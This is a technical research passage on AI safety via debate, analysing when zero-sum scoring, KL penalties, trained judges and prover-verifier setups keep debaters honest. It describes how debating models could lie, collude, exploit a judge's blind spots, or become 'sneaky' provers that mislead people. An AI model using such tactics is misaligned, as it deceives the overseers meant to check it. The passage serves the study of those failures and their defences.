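A deduction for Alice's own wordiness is like the cost of troops in a Colonel Blotto game, where two players spread forces over several battlefields. *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs* (2024) adds each player's costs to the other player's payoff. This makes the game zero-sum without changing its Nash equilibria, because neither player can influence the opponent's costs.

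A penalty that replaces the reward, instead of being subtracted from it, can break the opposition between debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) uses both kinds of penalty. It subtracts an amount proportional to the number of words over a limit, and it replaces the whole reward with −1 when a debater's output lacks the required format. Suppose a better critique from Bob lowers Alice's chance of winning by 0.3, whether or not her answer is well formed. Her reward falls by 0.3 if the answer is well formed but stays at −1 if it is malformed. Bob's reward rises by 0.3 in both cases. No rescaling of the two rewards can make these incentives opposite, so the game is no longer strategically zero-sum.

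This particular break does little harm. Take the setting of the earlier bound on dishonest weight, in which honesty beats dishonest opponents by a margin $g$. Let $a^*$ and $b^*$ be the honest policies, write A and B for debaters 1 and 2, and let bars denote averages over actual play. Since neither debater can gain more than its regret by switching to honesty,

$$r(a^*,y) - d_A(a^*,y) \le \bar r - \bar d_A + e_A, \qquad -r(x,b^*) - d_B(x,b^*) \le -\bar r - \bar d_B + e_B.$$

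The margins give $r(a^*,y) \ge v + g w_B$ and $r(x,b^*) \le v - g w_A$. Adding everything up,

$$g\,(w_A + w_B) \le e_A + e_B + \big[d_A(a^*,y) + d_B(x,b^*)\big] - \big[\bar d_A + \bar d_B\big].$$

The first bracket is the penalties the debaters would incur if each unilaterally switched to honesty, and the second is the penalties they incur now. A penalty that honest policies never incur therefore can't weaken the bound, even if it replaces the whole reward. An honest debater can always format its output correctly, so format penalties can't weaken the bound.

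Word limits are safe only if an honest argument fits within them. If an honest critique of Alice's answer has to exceed the limit and Bob loses 0.04 in reward as a result, then with $g = 0.2$ the bound on dishonest weight can rise by 20 percentage points.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trains an attacker against a defender, justifies its formatting rewards differently. It treats them as penalties that enforce constraints on an underlying zero-sum game, and claims only that the error in the equilibrium is bounded when the penalty weight is finite. The inequality above holds without a large penalty weight, but only if the good policy avoids the penalties.

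### Draws and shared bonuses

Vojtech Kovarik argued in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* that the zero-sum assumption is critical and that changes to the reward that look helpful may break debate. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but confuse the judge 10% of the time.

Suppose a debater wins half its debates if it stays silent about a flaw. Pointing out the flaw confuses the judge 10% of the time, which leads to a draw, and otherwise raises the debater's chance of winning by 5 points, to 55%. If a draw counts as half a win, pointing out the flaw earns 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545 on average, more than the 0.5 from staying silent, so the debater does it. If a draw counts as a loss for both debaters, pointing out the flaw earns only 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, so staying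 silent is better.

Counting a draw as a double loss deducts 0.5 from each debater. If current play never ends in a draw, but would 10% of the time if either debater switched to honesty, the first bracket in the inequality is 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. With $g = 0.2$, that adds 50 percentage points to the bound.

Giving both debaters a bonus when the verdict is right requires questions with known answers, and it can help or hurt. If the judge is right at least as often after either debater switches to honesty, the bonus can only tighten the bound. The bonus can loosen the bound if the judge is right more often under a joint habit, such as a misleading style of argument that the judge happens to read correctly as long as both debaters use it. If the judge is right 95% of the time under this habit and 80% of the time when either debater alone abandons it, a bonus of 0.1 adds 0.1 × (1.9 − 1.6)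 = 0.03 to the right-hand side, or 15 percentage points with the same margin. A large bonus also weakens the debaters' incentive to compete. A debater defending the wrong answer gets 1 for fooling the judge and the bonus for failing, so it would try to lose if the bonus were above 1.

*Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (2025) describes a general way to make such terms zero-sum, which it calls "zero-summing". Whenever one player receives a reward, another receives the negative of that amount. In debate, this means adding each debater's deduction to the other's reward. If both receive the same deduction, the additions cancel it exactly, so zero-summing removes a shared bonus or a shared penalty for draws.

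### The KL penalty when neither debater sees the other's text

People often say that KL penalties make debate general-sum. The two rewards indeed no longer add up to a constant, but whether the incentives change depends on who sees what. Suppose first that Alice and Bob answer at the same time. With reference policies $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ and penalty strength $t$, their expected rewards are

$$r(x,y) - t\,\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,\mu_A) \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - r(x,y) - t\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\mu_B), \quad \mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,\mu) = \sum_a x(a)\log\frac{x(a)}{\mu(a)}.$$

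Bob's penalty doesn't depend on what Alice does, so adding the amount of that penalty to her reward changes neither her regret nor her best reply. If we do the same for Bob with Alice's penalty, the rewards add up to 1 again.

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define their objective in exactly this way. They train a language model to write responses that people prefer to those of any competing model, and score a policy by its probability of being preferred, minus its own KL penalty, plus its opponent's. They prove that this constant-sum game has a unique Nash equilibrium. The opponent's penalty drops out of the gradient they use to train neural networks, leaving only the model's own. Ordinary training with a KL penalty on each debater is therefore already training on the constant-sum game. Later work on the same problem, including *Proximal Point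 Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), keeps both penalties in the objective.

The regret guarantee also holds in the penalised game. The KL penalty is convex, so the penalty on a debater's average policy is at most the average penalty on its policies during training. With this fact, the earlier proof shows that the average policies are within $e_A + e_B$ of equilibrium.

The cost is bias. At the new equilibrium, each debater still follows its reference model to some extent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, give the best reply to a fixed opponent: take the reference probability of each action and multiply it by the exponential of its expected payoff divided by $t$, then normalise. If honest actions earn $g$ more than dishonest ones and the reference model is honest with probability $h$, the dishonest share is

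$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{h}{1-h}\,e^{g/t}}.$$

If the reference model is equally likely to be honest or dishonest, the dishonest share is $1/(1+e^{g/t})$. For $g = 0.2$, the share is 1.8% at $t = 0.05$ and 27% at $t = 0.2$. If the reference model is dishonest nine times out of ten, these shares rise to 14% and 77%. Each debater would drift towards its reference model in the same way against an opponent that never learned, so this is not collusion.

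Developers who set $t$ to zero lose the penalty's stabilising effect on training. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) introduced the credited penalty because unpenalised learners can cycle around an equilibrium forever, and the penalty makes their policies settle. In the paper's experiments on a small poker game, letting the penalty strength decay to 0.05 gave the best result, while weaker penalties sometimes made training diverge.

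They also found that they could remove the bias by repeatedly solving the penalised game and making each solution the next reference model. In the two-action example, each round multiplies the odds of honesty by $e^{g/t}$ as long as the advantage stays at $g$. At $t = 0.2$, the dishonest share falls from 27% after the first round to 12% after the second and 0.7% after the fifth. Their convergence theorem assumes that every Nash equilibrium uses all available actions, so it does not cover debate games whose equilibria exclude lying. They conjecture that the result holds without this assumption.

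### The KL penalty when Bob answers Alice

In most debate protocols, Bob reads Alice's text before he writes. His policy then assigns a distribution over replies to every text she might produce, and his expected penalty is

$$t \sum_a x(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(b(\cdot\,|\,a)\,\|\,\mu_B(\cdot\,|\,a)\big),$$

where $a$ now stands for Alice's text. Her choice of text changes what Bob pays. The term depends on both policies, and the opposition breaks.

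The same happens to a length penalty if some of Alice's texts take longer to answer than others. It also happens in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), which trains a challenger to write hard tasks and a solver to answer them, with KL penalties on both. Its "zero-sum" version is exactly zero-sum only before these penalties are added.

Alice gains nothing directly from Bob's penalty, but she can benefit from its effect on him by choosing lies that his reference model is unlikely to refute. Let $\rho$ be the probability that this model refutes a given lie. The policy that always refutes the lie with the smallest penalty copies the reference model's successful refutations and discards its other responses. Its penalty is $t\ln(1/\rho)$ per lie, which offsets the margin $g$ in the inequality above. At $t = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.12 if the reference model refutes one lie in ten.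 If it refutes one in a million, the penalty is 0.69, which is larger than most plausible margins, so the inequality no longer limits how often Alice tells such lies.

Crediting each debater with the other's penalty makes the game constant-sum again. Perolat and colleagues apply the credit at every move and show that the game remains zero-sum even when players move in turn and have hidden information. Chen, Zhang and colleagues use the same credits in a game with several steps. They describe this as equivalent to penalizing each player only for its own departures from the reference, but that is exact only for a single step, because with more steps a player's moves also affect the situations in which its opponent is later penalized.

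The repair restores the regret guarantee, but it also rewards Alice for texts that push Bob away from his reference model. A small example shows the possible downside. Suppose Alice can write an honest text, with which she wins 70% of the time whatever Bob replies, or a lie, with which she wins unless Bob refutes it. Bob's reference model refutes 10% of lies, Alice's reference model lies half the time, and $t = 0.2$ for both players.

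If each debater's reward includes only its own penalty, Bob's best policy refutes 94% of lies. A lie is then worth 0.06 to Alice, and at equilibrium she lies 4% of the time. But each lie also increases Bob's penalty by 0.39 on average. With the credit, that amount is added to Alice's reward, so a lie is worth 0.45 to her and she lies 22% of the time. Low-regret learners are sure to approach the repaired game's equilibrium on average, but Alice lies more often there than she does without the credit. Weakening the penalty solves this. At $t = 0.05$, Alice lies less than once in 100,000 debates even with the credit.

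Perolat and colleagues give another repair that gives Alice no credit. It divides Bob's penalty after each text by the probability that Alice writes that text, so his expected penalty no longer depends on her policy. They note that the credit is better suited to learning from samples because it avoids this division. For language models, the division is unworkable because any given long text has a tiny probability. The division also penalizes Bob most after rare texts, so he seldom refutes rare lies. In the example, he refutes only 41% of lies at equilibrium, and Alice lies 37% of the time. Even at $t = 0.05$, she would lie about 9% of the time.

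A designer who wants both the guarantee and honest play therefore has to keep the penalty small relative to the margin, whether or not the debaters receive credits.

### Scoring that is deliberately not zero-sum

Abram Demski proposed giving up the zero-sum property. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, he assumes that every dishonest argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that convinces the judge. One debater makes a proposal, and the two then take turns. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the debater who made the new statement gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Points accumulate, and a debater can concede at any time.

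The extra lost point is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Suppose the debate ends after each turn with probability $p$, and the opponent refutes every lie it gets a chance to answer. If a refuted debater loses $L$ points, a false counterargument scores $1 - L(1-p)$ on average. With $L = 1$, which makes the game zero-sum, this equals $p$, so lying always beats conceding because the debate might end before the opponent can answer. With $L = 2$ it equals $2p - 1$, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

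However, each successful refutation now lowers the debaters' combined score by 1, so they maximize that score by not refuting each other. Kovarik had already raised this collusion objection in general form, saying that with any departure from fully opposed rewards, pointing out flaws may conflict with keeping the joint reward high. Demski answered that this worry treats the training process too much like a person. In a prisoner's dilemma, short-sighted training makes each player defect, even though both would gain by cooperating.

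He is right about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as the earlier example of attacking or going easy showed. But in Demski's debate, the value of an attack depends on what the opponent will say next. Demski compares the game to an iterated prisoner's dilemma if false defeaters are always available, and accepts that it may have many equilibria.

Rohin Shah pointed out a dishonest equilibrium in the comments. Alice opens with a lie. Bob gains 1 point for refuting it, but then loses 2 if Alice defeats his refutation with another lie. If she would succeed with probability $q$, refuting earns Bob $1 - 2q$ on average, so he concedes whenever $q$ exceeds one half. He does this to avoid a loss, without any collusion with Alice. The penalty meant to deter lies therefore also deters honest refutations. Under the zero-sum rule, refuting earns $1 - q$ on average, which is never negative.

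Shah also argued that if every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing counterargument, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. He still thought false counterarguments might be harder to find than true ones, so training could reach honesty first.

One of his other arguments is about lie detectors. If interpretability tools could detect deliberate deception, developers might want to punish it, but in ordinary debate one side often has to defend a wrong answer. Shah replied that if both debaters answer at the same time, both can be honest. In that case there is no need to give up opposed rewards. A fine $f$ for every dishonest debate is one that honest policies never pay, so the inequality gives

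$$w_A + w_B \le \frac{e_A + e_B}{g + f}.$$

### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) drops the opposition entirely. A generator answers questions, and several other language models, called discriminators, each report whether an answer is correct. No one checks the reports against the truth. Each discriminator's reward depends on how informative its reports are about its peers' reports. With only two discriminators, both always receive the same reward.

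The scoring works as follows:

1. Split a batch of questions into two groups.
2. For each pair of discriminators and each group, count the four possible combinations of reports in a two-by-two table.
3. Take the determinant of each table, and pay both discriminators the product of the two determinants.

A discriminator gets no reward for merely agreeing with its peers. If it calls every answer correct, one row of its table is zero, which makes the determinant zero. If it randomly reverses a share $\varepsilon$ of its judgments, its expected reward from each peer is multiplied by $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so reversing one in ten reduces that reward by 36%.

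The paper derives from this that truthful reporting, meaning reporting one's own judgment whether or not it is correct, is a dominant strategy. The proof requires at least two discriminators and four questions per batch. It also assumes that the questions come from the same distribution, that each discriminator applies the same reporting strategy to all of them, and that the discriminators' judgments are independent given the true answer.

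Truthful reporting is only weakly dominant, however. Reversing every report gives $\varepsilon = 1$ and the same reward as telling the truth. If all the discriminators call everything correct, every reward is zero and no discriminator can raise its own reward by changing alone. This is a Nash equilibrium with no regret, but the reports carry no information, so low regret by itself doesn't lead to truthful reports.

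The learning theorems exclude such equilibria by assuming that training starts near the truth. The first shows that total regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds if the rewards have bounded gradients and are concave in each player's own policy near a truthful reference policy. The algorithm keeps all policies in that neighbourhood. The second states that the policies converge to a unique, truthful Nash equilibrium. Its proof takes for granted that the players' reward gradients are jointly strictly monotone. This condition pulls all the policies towards a single point, but it doesn't follow from concavity in each player's own policy.

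The method did improve accuracy in the experiments. The majority vote of the discriminators reached 87.0% on hard school science questions, compared with 78.0% for the best alternative, and 70.7% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 60.0%. The method adjusts the probabilities of the discriminators' reports without changing the models' weights, so the theorems apply to far smaller policies than those in debate training.

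Independence seems the hardest of the assumptions to meet with language models, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes even if they never communicate. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the discriminators run separately, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes. If two discriminators both treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness, their reports share information about tone, and the scoring rule rewards them for it.

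## What changes when the judge is trained too

Kenton and colleagues keep their judge frozen throughout debate training, and the guarantees so far also assume a frozen judge. Such a judge has fixed blind spots, and debaters rewarded for winning will tend to find them. The obvious response is to train the judge alongside the debaters, which adds a third player with its own reward.

### The judge as a third player

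Let $c$ be the judge's policy, which maps a transcript to Alice's probability of winning, $r(a,b,c)$. The debaters' rewards are still $r$ and $1-r$, so they are exactly opposed under every fixed judge. If the judge receives a reward $u_J$, for example for being right, the three rewards add up to $1 + u_J$. The judge has an incentive to learn only if $u_J$ varies with play, and then the total varies too, so the three-player game is general-sum.

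Making the three payoffs sum to a constant wouldn't restore the guarantee. Suppose a bystander with only one strategy joins the two drivers at the crossing, and the bystander's payoff is minus the sum of theirs. The three payoffs now add up to zero, but the traffic light is still a CCE. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues) notes that Nash equilibria are as hard to compute in three-person zero-sum games as in general two-person games.

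To see where the earlier proof fails, write $a_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ for the three policies in round $t$. Alice's regret compares her with an honest policy $a^*$ while holding Bob's and the judge's histories fixed, and Bob's regret does the same with $b^*$. Adding the two inequalities still cancels the average verdict:

$$\frac1T\sum_t r(a^*, b_t, c_t) - \frac1T\sum_t r(a_t, b^*, c_t) \le e_A + e_B.$$

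The left-hand side depends only on the debaters' marginals when the judge is frozen. If the judge changes during training, the left-hand side also depends on which judge each debater faced when it argued in a given way.

We can still get a bound on dishonesty. Suppose that under some good reference judge honesty has the margin $g$ used before. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the current judge undervalues the honest side in these two hypothetical debates, averaged over the run. Then

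$$w_A + w_B \le \frac{e_A + e_B + 2\delta}{g}.$$

This is the earlier bound for almost opposed rewards, with $\delta$ in place of $D$.

The effect of the judge's errors on the bound depends heavily on when they occur. Suppose the judge falls for a certain trick during a tenth of the run, and during that time scores an honest reply to the trick 0.5 too low. Alice uses the trick in a tenth of her debates. If she spreads those debates evenly over the run, the error averages 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005 and adds 2.5 percentage points to the bound at $g = 0.2$. If she uses the trick only while it works, which is what her training rewards, the error averages 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and adds 25 points, even though the judge's average accuracy on the trick is the same in both cases.

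### What the judge learns from

The size of $\delta$ depends on the judge's training signal. Debaters can't influence labels for the right answer. But people can only label questions they can already answer, so training on these labels relies on the judge evaluating debates equally well on other questions. A judge can also score well on labelled questions by learning the subject and ignoring the debate, but that knowledge helps little on the questions where debate is most needed.

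A judge that learns to predict human verdicts has a target that depends only on the transcript, so copying the human is its best policy whatever the debaters do. It copies the human's mistakes too, and it only has to be accurate on transcripts that come up in training. If no debater ever answers a trick honestly, the judge can misjudge the honest answer and still have no regret. The debater who could have given that answer has no regret either, because it would have lost under this judge.

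A designer can reduce this problem by adding honest debaters to the judge's training data. Suppose an honest policy replaces Alice in a share $\lambda$ of the judge's debates and Bob in another share $\lambda$. If the judge's mean squared error relative to the human is at most $e_J$ overall, it is at most $e_J/\lambda$ on each of these two groups of debates, so $\delta \le \sqrt{e_J/\lambda}$. For $e_J = 0.0001$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this gives $\delta \le 0.032$, which can still add as much as 32 percentage points to the bound at $g = 0.2$. The method also requires a supply of honest arguments, which debate training was supposed to produce.

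The worst case is a training signal that the debaters can influence. Suppose the judge learns from concessions, with the label "Alice was right" whenever Bob gives up. If Bob always gives up, the judge learns to side with Alice, and Bob would then lose even if he objected. This is a Nash equilibrium however bad Alice's answers are, because the judge predicts its labels perfectly, Alice always wins, and Bob can't do better. Even an algorithm that found Nash equilibria wouldn't prevent it. The outcome resembles the one in the peer elicitation game where every discriminator calls everything correct.

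### Games that split into pairs

Low regret is enough in one well-known class of games with more than two players, zero-sum polymatrix games. In a polymatrix game, each player picks one strategy, uses it in a separate two-player game with each of the others, and receives the sum of its payoffs from those games. The game is zero-sum if all the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Cai and colleagues prove that the marginals of every CCE of such a game form a Nash equilibrium.

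Their proof extends the two-player one. Let $x$ be the players' marginals and $x_{-i}$ those of everyone except player $i$. Each part of player $i$'s payoff involves one opponent at a time, so correlation among the opponents makes no difference to what $i$ would earn by deviating to a fixed strategy $s$. Low regret therefore gives

$$\max_s u_i(s, x_{-i}) \le \bar u_i + e_i \quad\text{for every player } i.$$

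The average payoffs $\bar u_i$ add up to zero, and so do the payoffs when the players play $x$ independently. Summing over the players shows that their gains from deviating from $x$ total at most the sum of their regrets.

Even zero-sum polymatrix games lack some properties of two-player zero-sum games. A player's payoff can differ between equilibria, and its equilibrium strategy may not maximize the payoff it can guarantee. Cai and colleagues give a three-player example, built from coin-matching games, in which one player chooses heads in two Nash equilibria but earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. Against a different opponent, that player could lose 1 by choosing heads, whereas mixing heads and tails would guarantee it 0 on average. Low-regret play may therefore reach an equilibrium and still leave a player exposed to opponents it did not meet in training.

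*Zero-sum Polymatrix Markov Games* extends the theorem to games with several steps in which, in each state, a single player controls what state comes next. Debates in which speakers take turns meet this condition, since only the current speaker adds to the transcript.

Debate doesn't meet the requirement that each player's payoff be a sum of parts that each depend on only two players. Suppose Alice can use a genuine quotation or a made-up one, Bob can dispute it or let it pass, and the judge can look up disputed quotations or not. Alice wins half her debates with a genuine quotation and 60% with a made-up one, except that she loses if Bob disputes a made-up quotation and the judge looks it up. When Alice makes up a quotation, the judge's choice affects her payoff only if Bob disputes it, so her payoff can't be the sum of an Alice–Bob part and an Alice–judge part.

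Correlation between Bob and the judge then changes what Alice gains from lying. If Bob disputes in half the rounds and the judge looks things up in half the rounds, there are three cases to compare:

| When Bob disputes and the judge checks | Made-up quotations exposed | Alice's win rate with them |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 45% |
| Always in the same rounds | 50% | 30% |
| Never in the same rounds | 0% | 60% |

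Bob's marginal and the judge's marginal are the same in every row. Making up quotations beats the honest 50% only in the last.

Judges could avoid this problem by scoring each argument separately and naming the higher scorer with a probability that depends linearly on the difference between the scores. The debaters' payoffs would then split into pairwise terms. But Cai and colleagues also show that every zero-sum polymatrix game has the same payoffs as one in which each pair plays a constant-sum game, so Alice and the judge would have to be opponents. When Alice is right, though, she and a judge rewarded for accuracy both gain if the judge scores her argument highly. The theorem would apply only if the judge were rewarded for giving both debaters low scores.

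Results about particular algorithms can also depend on having only two players. In *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2022) link how far one player's strategy moves during training to how far the other's does, and note that this link no longer holds in general games with more players.

### When the judge commits first

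Another way to get a guarantee is to change the order of play. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, replies to it. If $\beta(s)$ is the follower's best reply to the leader's strategy $s$, the leader chooses

$$s^* \in \arg\max_s\; u_L\big(s, \beta(s)\big).$$

Unlike a player in a Nash equilibrium, the leader takes into account how the follower will react to a change.

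This difference turned out to be decisive in Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They train a judge, which they call the verifier, on true labels for yes-or-no questions. A more powerful prover always argues for "yes". The aim is a judging rule that is complete, so that some prover can convince the judge whenever the answer is "yes", and sound, so that no prover can when the answer is "no". They compared different orders of play:

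| Order of play | Does equilibrium guarantee a complete and sound rule? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge commits, then prover | Yes | Nothing |
| Both choose at once | No | The judge ignores the prover |
| Prover commits, then judge | No | The prover's messages carry no information |
| Judge chooses after seeing the question | No | The judge just gives the known label |

(In the first three rows, the judge commits before it sees the question.)

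Low-regret learning corresponds to a game in which the judge and prover move simultaneously. If the judge ignores the prover and the prover sends noise, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium and therefore a CCE. Suppose the judge gets 70% of a balanced set of questions right without help. If it switched to a sound rule while the prover kept sending noise, it would have to reject every claim and would be right only 50% of the time. A judge that moved first would expect the prover to respond with real proofs. Regret doesn't account for that response because it is calculated with the prover's past moves held fixed.

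Training doesn't have to end up there. In one experiment by Anil and colleagues, the task was to say whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing patch, and the judge learned to check that patch. Judges trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive, which suggests that the adversarial training mattered.

Later systems give the adversary its own role. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small judges in rounds against "helpful" provers, which write correct solutions, and "sneaky" provers, which write incorrect solutions meant to pass. The judges became harder to fool and the helpful provers more accurate. Over these rounds, people with limited time got better at checking the helpful provers' solutions but worse at checking the sneaky provers'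 solutions, so the training also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

Training the helpful provers to be checkable also made them less accurate. On school mathematics they reached 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this loss by leaving the solving to a separate, fixed model. A "translator" rewrites that model's solution in checkable form, and a sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. Their system reached 56.9% accuracy, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the results easier to check.

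Kim and Lee prove that equilibria in which the judge leads are exactly those with faithful translations and a complete and sound judge. Their training only approximates having the judge lead. In each round they train a fresh judge on a mixture of all translators so far, weighting each round twice as heavily as the one before, and then train fresh translators against that judge. The judge therefore learns from past tricks without accounting for the new ones that translators will develop in response to it. In the second round the sneaky translator needed more training to find convincing false proofs, so the judge had become more robust. Two rounds are too few to show whether the process converges.

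*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyses a related system with a helpful searcher, a sneaky searcher and a generator that decides which evidence to accept. In an idealised version with Stackelberg play, the helpful searcher supplies the easiest sufficient evidence and the sneaky one supplies the hardest. The sneaky searcher strongly influences where the generator sets its threshold.

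*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) comes closest to addressing the problem of correlated debaters. It proves that a judge can safely use two cooperating provers if and only if the judge is the leader in an approximate *correlated* Stackelberg equilibrium. The provers may share a random signal before they start, and the judge's rule must withstand every strategy they could coordinate using that signal. This requirement is much stronger than low regret for the judge and both provers. In a debate run, the debaters' shared training history could serve as the signal.

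Finding such equilibria is harder than describing them. One method the paper discusses updates the prover much faster than the judge and adjusts the judge's update for the prover's expected response. This method converges only locally, and the adjustment takes too much computation for a large prover. The paper's experiments didn't use it. They trained GPT-4o provers and a GPT-4o-mini judge together on spotting subtle bugs in code. Every protocol tested, including debate, modestly improved on a judge trained alone.

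Those experiments also ran into a feedback loop. The training data contained only debates that the judge had decided correctly. In the debate protocol, the judge initially accepted too few programs, so correct acceptances were rare in the data, and each round of training made it accept even fewer. Replacing some of the judge's decisions with the true label largely stopped this. It also reduced the share of programs that the judge got wrong in all ten test runs, especially in debate.

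### Prover-estimator debate and the order of the debaters

The order in which the debaters commit to their strategies also matters. In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability. The judge is fixed, and the debaters' payoffs are exactly opposed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads.

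This result relies on two facts. First, an honest Alice with a good argument wins against every Bob, however much computing power he has. Second, for every fixed Alice who often answers wrongly, there is a Bob who keeps her reward low using only moderately more computing power than she does. The proof builds this Bob out of calls to Alice, adjusting his probabilities step by step until she can't tell them from the truth. Bob has to come second because he can be built only once Alice's strategy is fixed.

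Both facts rely on the corrected version of July 2026. The main theorem of an earlier preprint contained an error, which Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed. The error concerned stability, the condition that small errors about subclaims can't overturn the main claim. The mistaken definition used conditional probabilities. Under the corrected one, an argument is $\rho$-stable if the main claim is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If two thirds of many studies support a drug, for example, the claim that most studies support it is 4-stable. Only the honest Alice needs a stable argument, since Bob can defeat a false argument whether or not it is stable.

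Simultaneous low-regret learning may not give the same result here, because Bob's computing power is limited. In an ordinary two-player zero-sum game it would, since a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does exactly as well as in a Nash equilibrium. Bob's external regret compares him with one fixed strategy played against all the Alices of the training run, but the theorem only supplies a good reply to each Alice separately. A single reply to the whole mixture might have to consult many different Alices, and its size could grow with their variety.

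If such a reply exists within Bob's limits, the argument goes through. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers over the run, $d$ the depth of the debate and $\varepsilon$ the error parameter of the theorem. An honest Alice can secure about $(1-2\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$, and Bob's reply holds the actual Alices to about $(1-w+\varepsilon)/\rho^{d+1}$. With their regrets included, this gives

$$w \le 3\varepsilon + \rho^{d+1}(e_A + e_B).$$

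We can avoid the assumption by updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend, so that he stays close to a best reply to her current strategy. If he falls short of that best reply by at most $e_B$ on average, we can apply the theorem to each of Alice's strategies in turn to get the same bound. Alice only needs low external regret, and she doesn't have to anticipate Bob's replies as a true leader would.

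With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, the factor $\rho^{d+1}$ is 256, so the two errors together must stay below 0.00004 to add no more than one percentage point of wrong answers. The same factor applies to the errors of a learned judge that replaces the human. If its final-round verdicts were off by 0.0001 on average, in the directions that favour dishonesty, they could add about 5 percentage points of wrong answers.

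The order in which the debaters commit is easy to confuse with the order between prover and judge. Anil and colleagues found that a prover who commits before the judge has no reason to be informative, while prover-estimator debate needs the prover, Alice, to commit before her opponent, Bob. Both orders are satisfied if the judge commits first, Alice second and Bob last. In training, that would mean updating Bob fastest and the judge slowest.

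### A fixed judge that the debaters have to discover

Even a judge that never changes can cause trouble if the debaters don't know how it decides, a problem Lechner and colleagues study. In each round, a Proposer chooses a yes-or-no answer and argues for it against a Responder, and the judge declares which answer the transcript proves. The debaters know only a class of rules that contains the judge's fixed rule, and they never see the true answers. Under every rule in the class, a Proposer with the right answer has arguments that no reply can overturn.

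Unlike external regret, their notion of regret compares each debater with one who knows the judge's rule. Such a Proposer would never lose, so the Proposer's regret $R_P$ is the number of debates it loses. The Responder's regret $R_R$ is the number it loses minus the number $U$ in which the Proposer's argument was irrefutable. Irrefutable arguments are always for the right answer, so at most $T - U$ of the $T$ rounds contain a wrong answer. Exactly one debater loses each round, so $R_P + R_R = T - U$, and the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two regrets.

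This bound is useful only if the regrets can be small. In the paper's main example, the judge always declares the right answer to one special question, whatever the debaters argue. On every other question the right answer is "no", but the Proposer has to guess which of two arguments is irrefutable and can't learn this from earlier questions, so any strategy has a worst-case regret of at least $T/2$ over $T$ rounds. A Proposer that keeps guessing at random on the special question has a worst-case regret of $T/2$, so it counts as optimal. If the special question comes up in every round, this Proposer makes $T/2$ mistakes on average. Debaters who cooperate to find the right answers make at most one, because the first verdict on the special question reveals the answer.

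The example shows a weakness in that standard of optimality more than in opposition. A Proposer could remember the first verdict, never err on the special question again, and still have the same worst-case regret. Ordinary no-regret learning would also force it to improve, because always giving the right answer is a fixed strategy that would have won every round. The example does show that optimising opposed debaters for the worst case doesn't ensure they learn what they easily could.

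The paper's results on wrong verdicts are more worrying, since they also apply to cooperating debaters. For every $d$, there is a class of rules that debaters can learn with at most $d$ mistakes if all verdicts are correct, but that takes at least on the order of $dk$ mistakes to learn if $k$ verdicts are wrong. In the construction, the debaters have $4d$ possible arguments. If the answer is "yes", exactly one argument convinces the judge, and if it is "no", none does. Each wrong verdict hides one success, so the debaters may have to try every argument more than $k$ times before they can rule out a "yes".

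With $d = 100$ and $k = 10$, any learner makes about 1,000 mistakes on average in the first 4,000 rounds, although only 0.25% of the verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, $k$ wrong labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus a term that grows more slowly. One method for debate makes at most $16kd$ mistakes in expectation for any class of rules with error-free bound $d$, so $kd$ is the right order of magnitude. The lower bound assumes an adversary who chooses which verdicts to falsify after seeing the arguments, and random errors could cause fewer mistakes.

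Lechner and colleagues don't model a judge that learns, but one can apply their result to retraining by counting a verdict as wrong whenever the final judge would have decided it differently. Retraining that corrects a few verdicts could then leave the debaters with far more to relearn than those few cases, especially if they had learned which arguments work from those verdicts.

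## Two small games in which dishonest play survives without a Nash equilibrium

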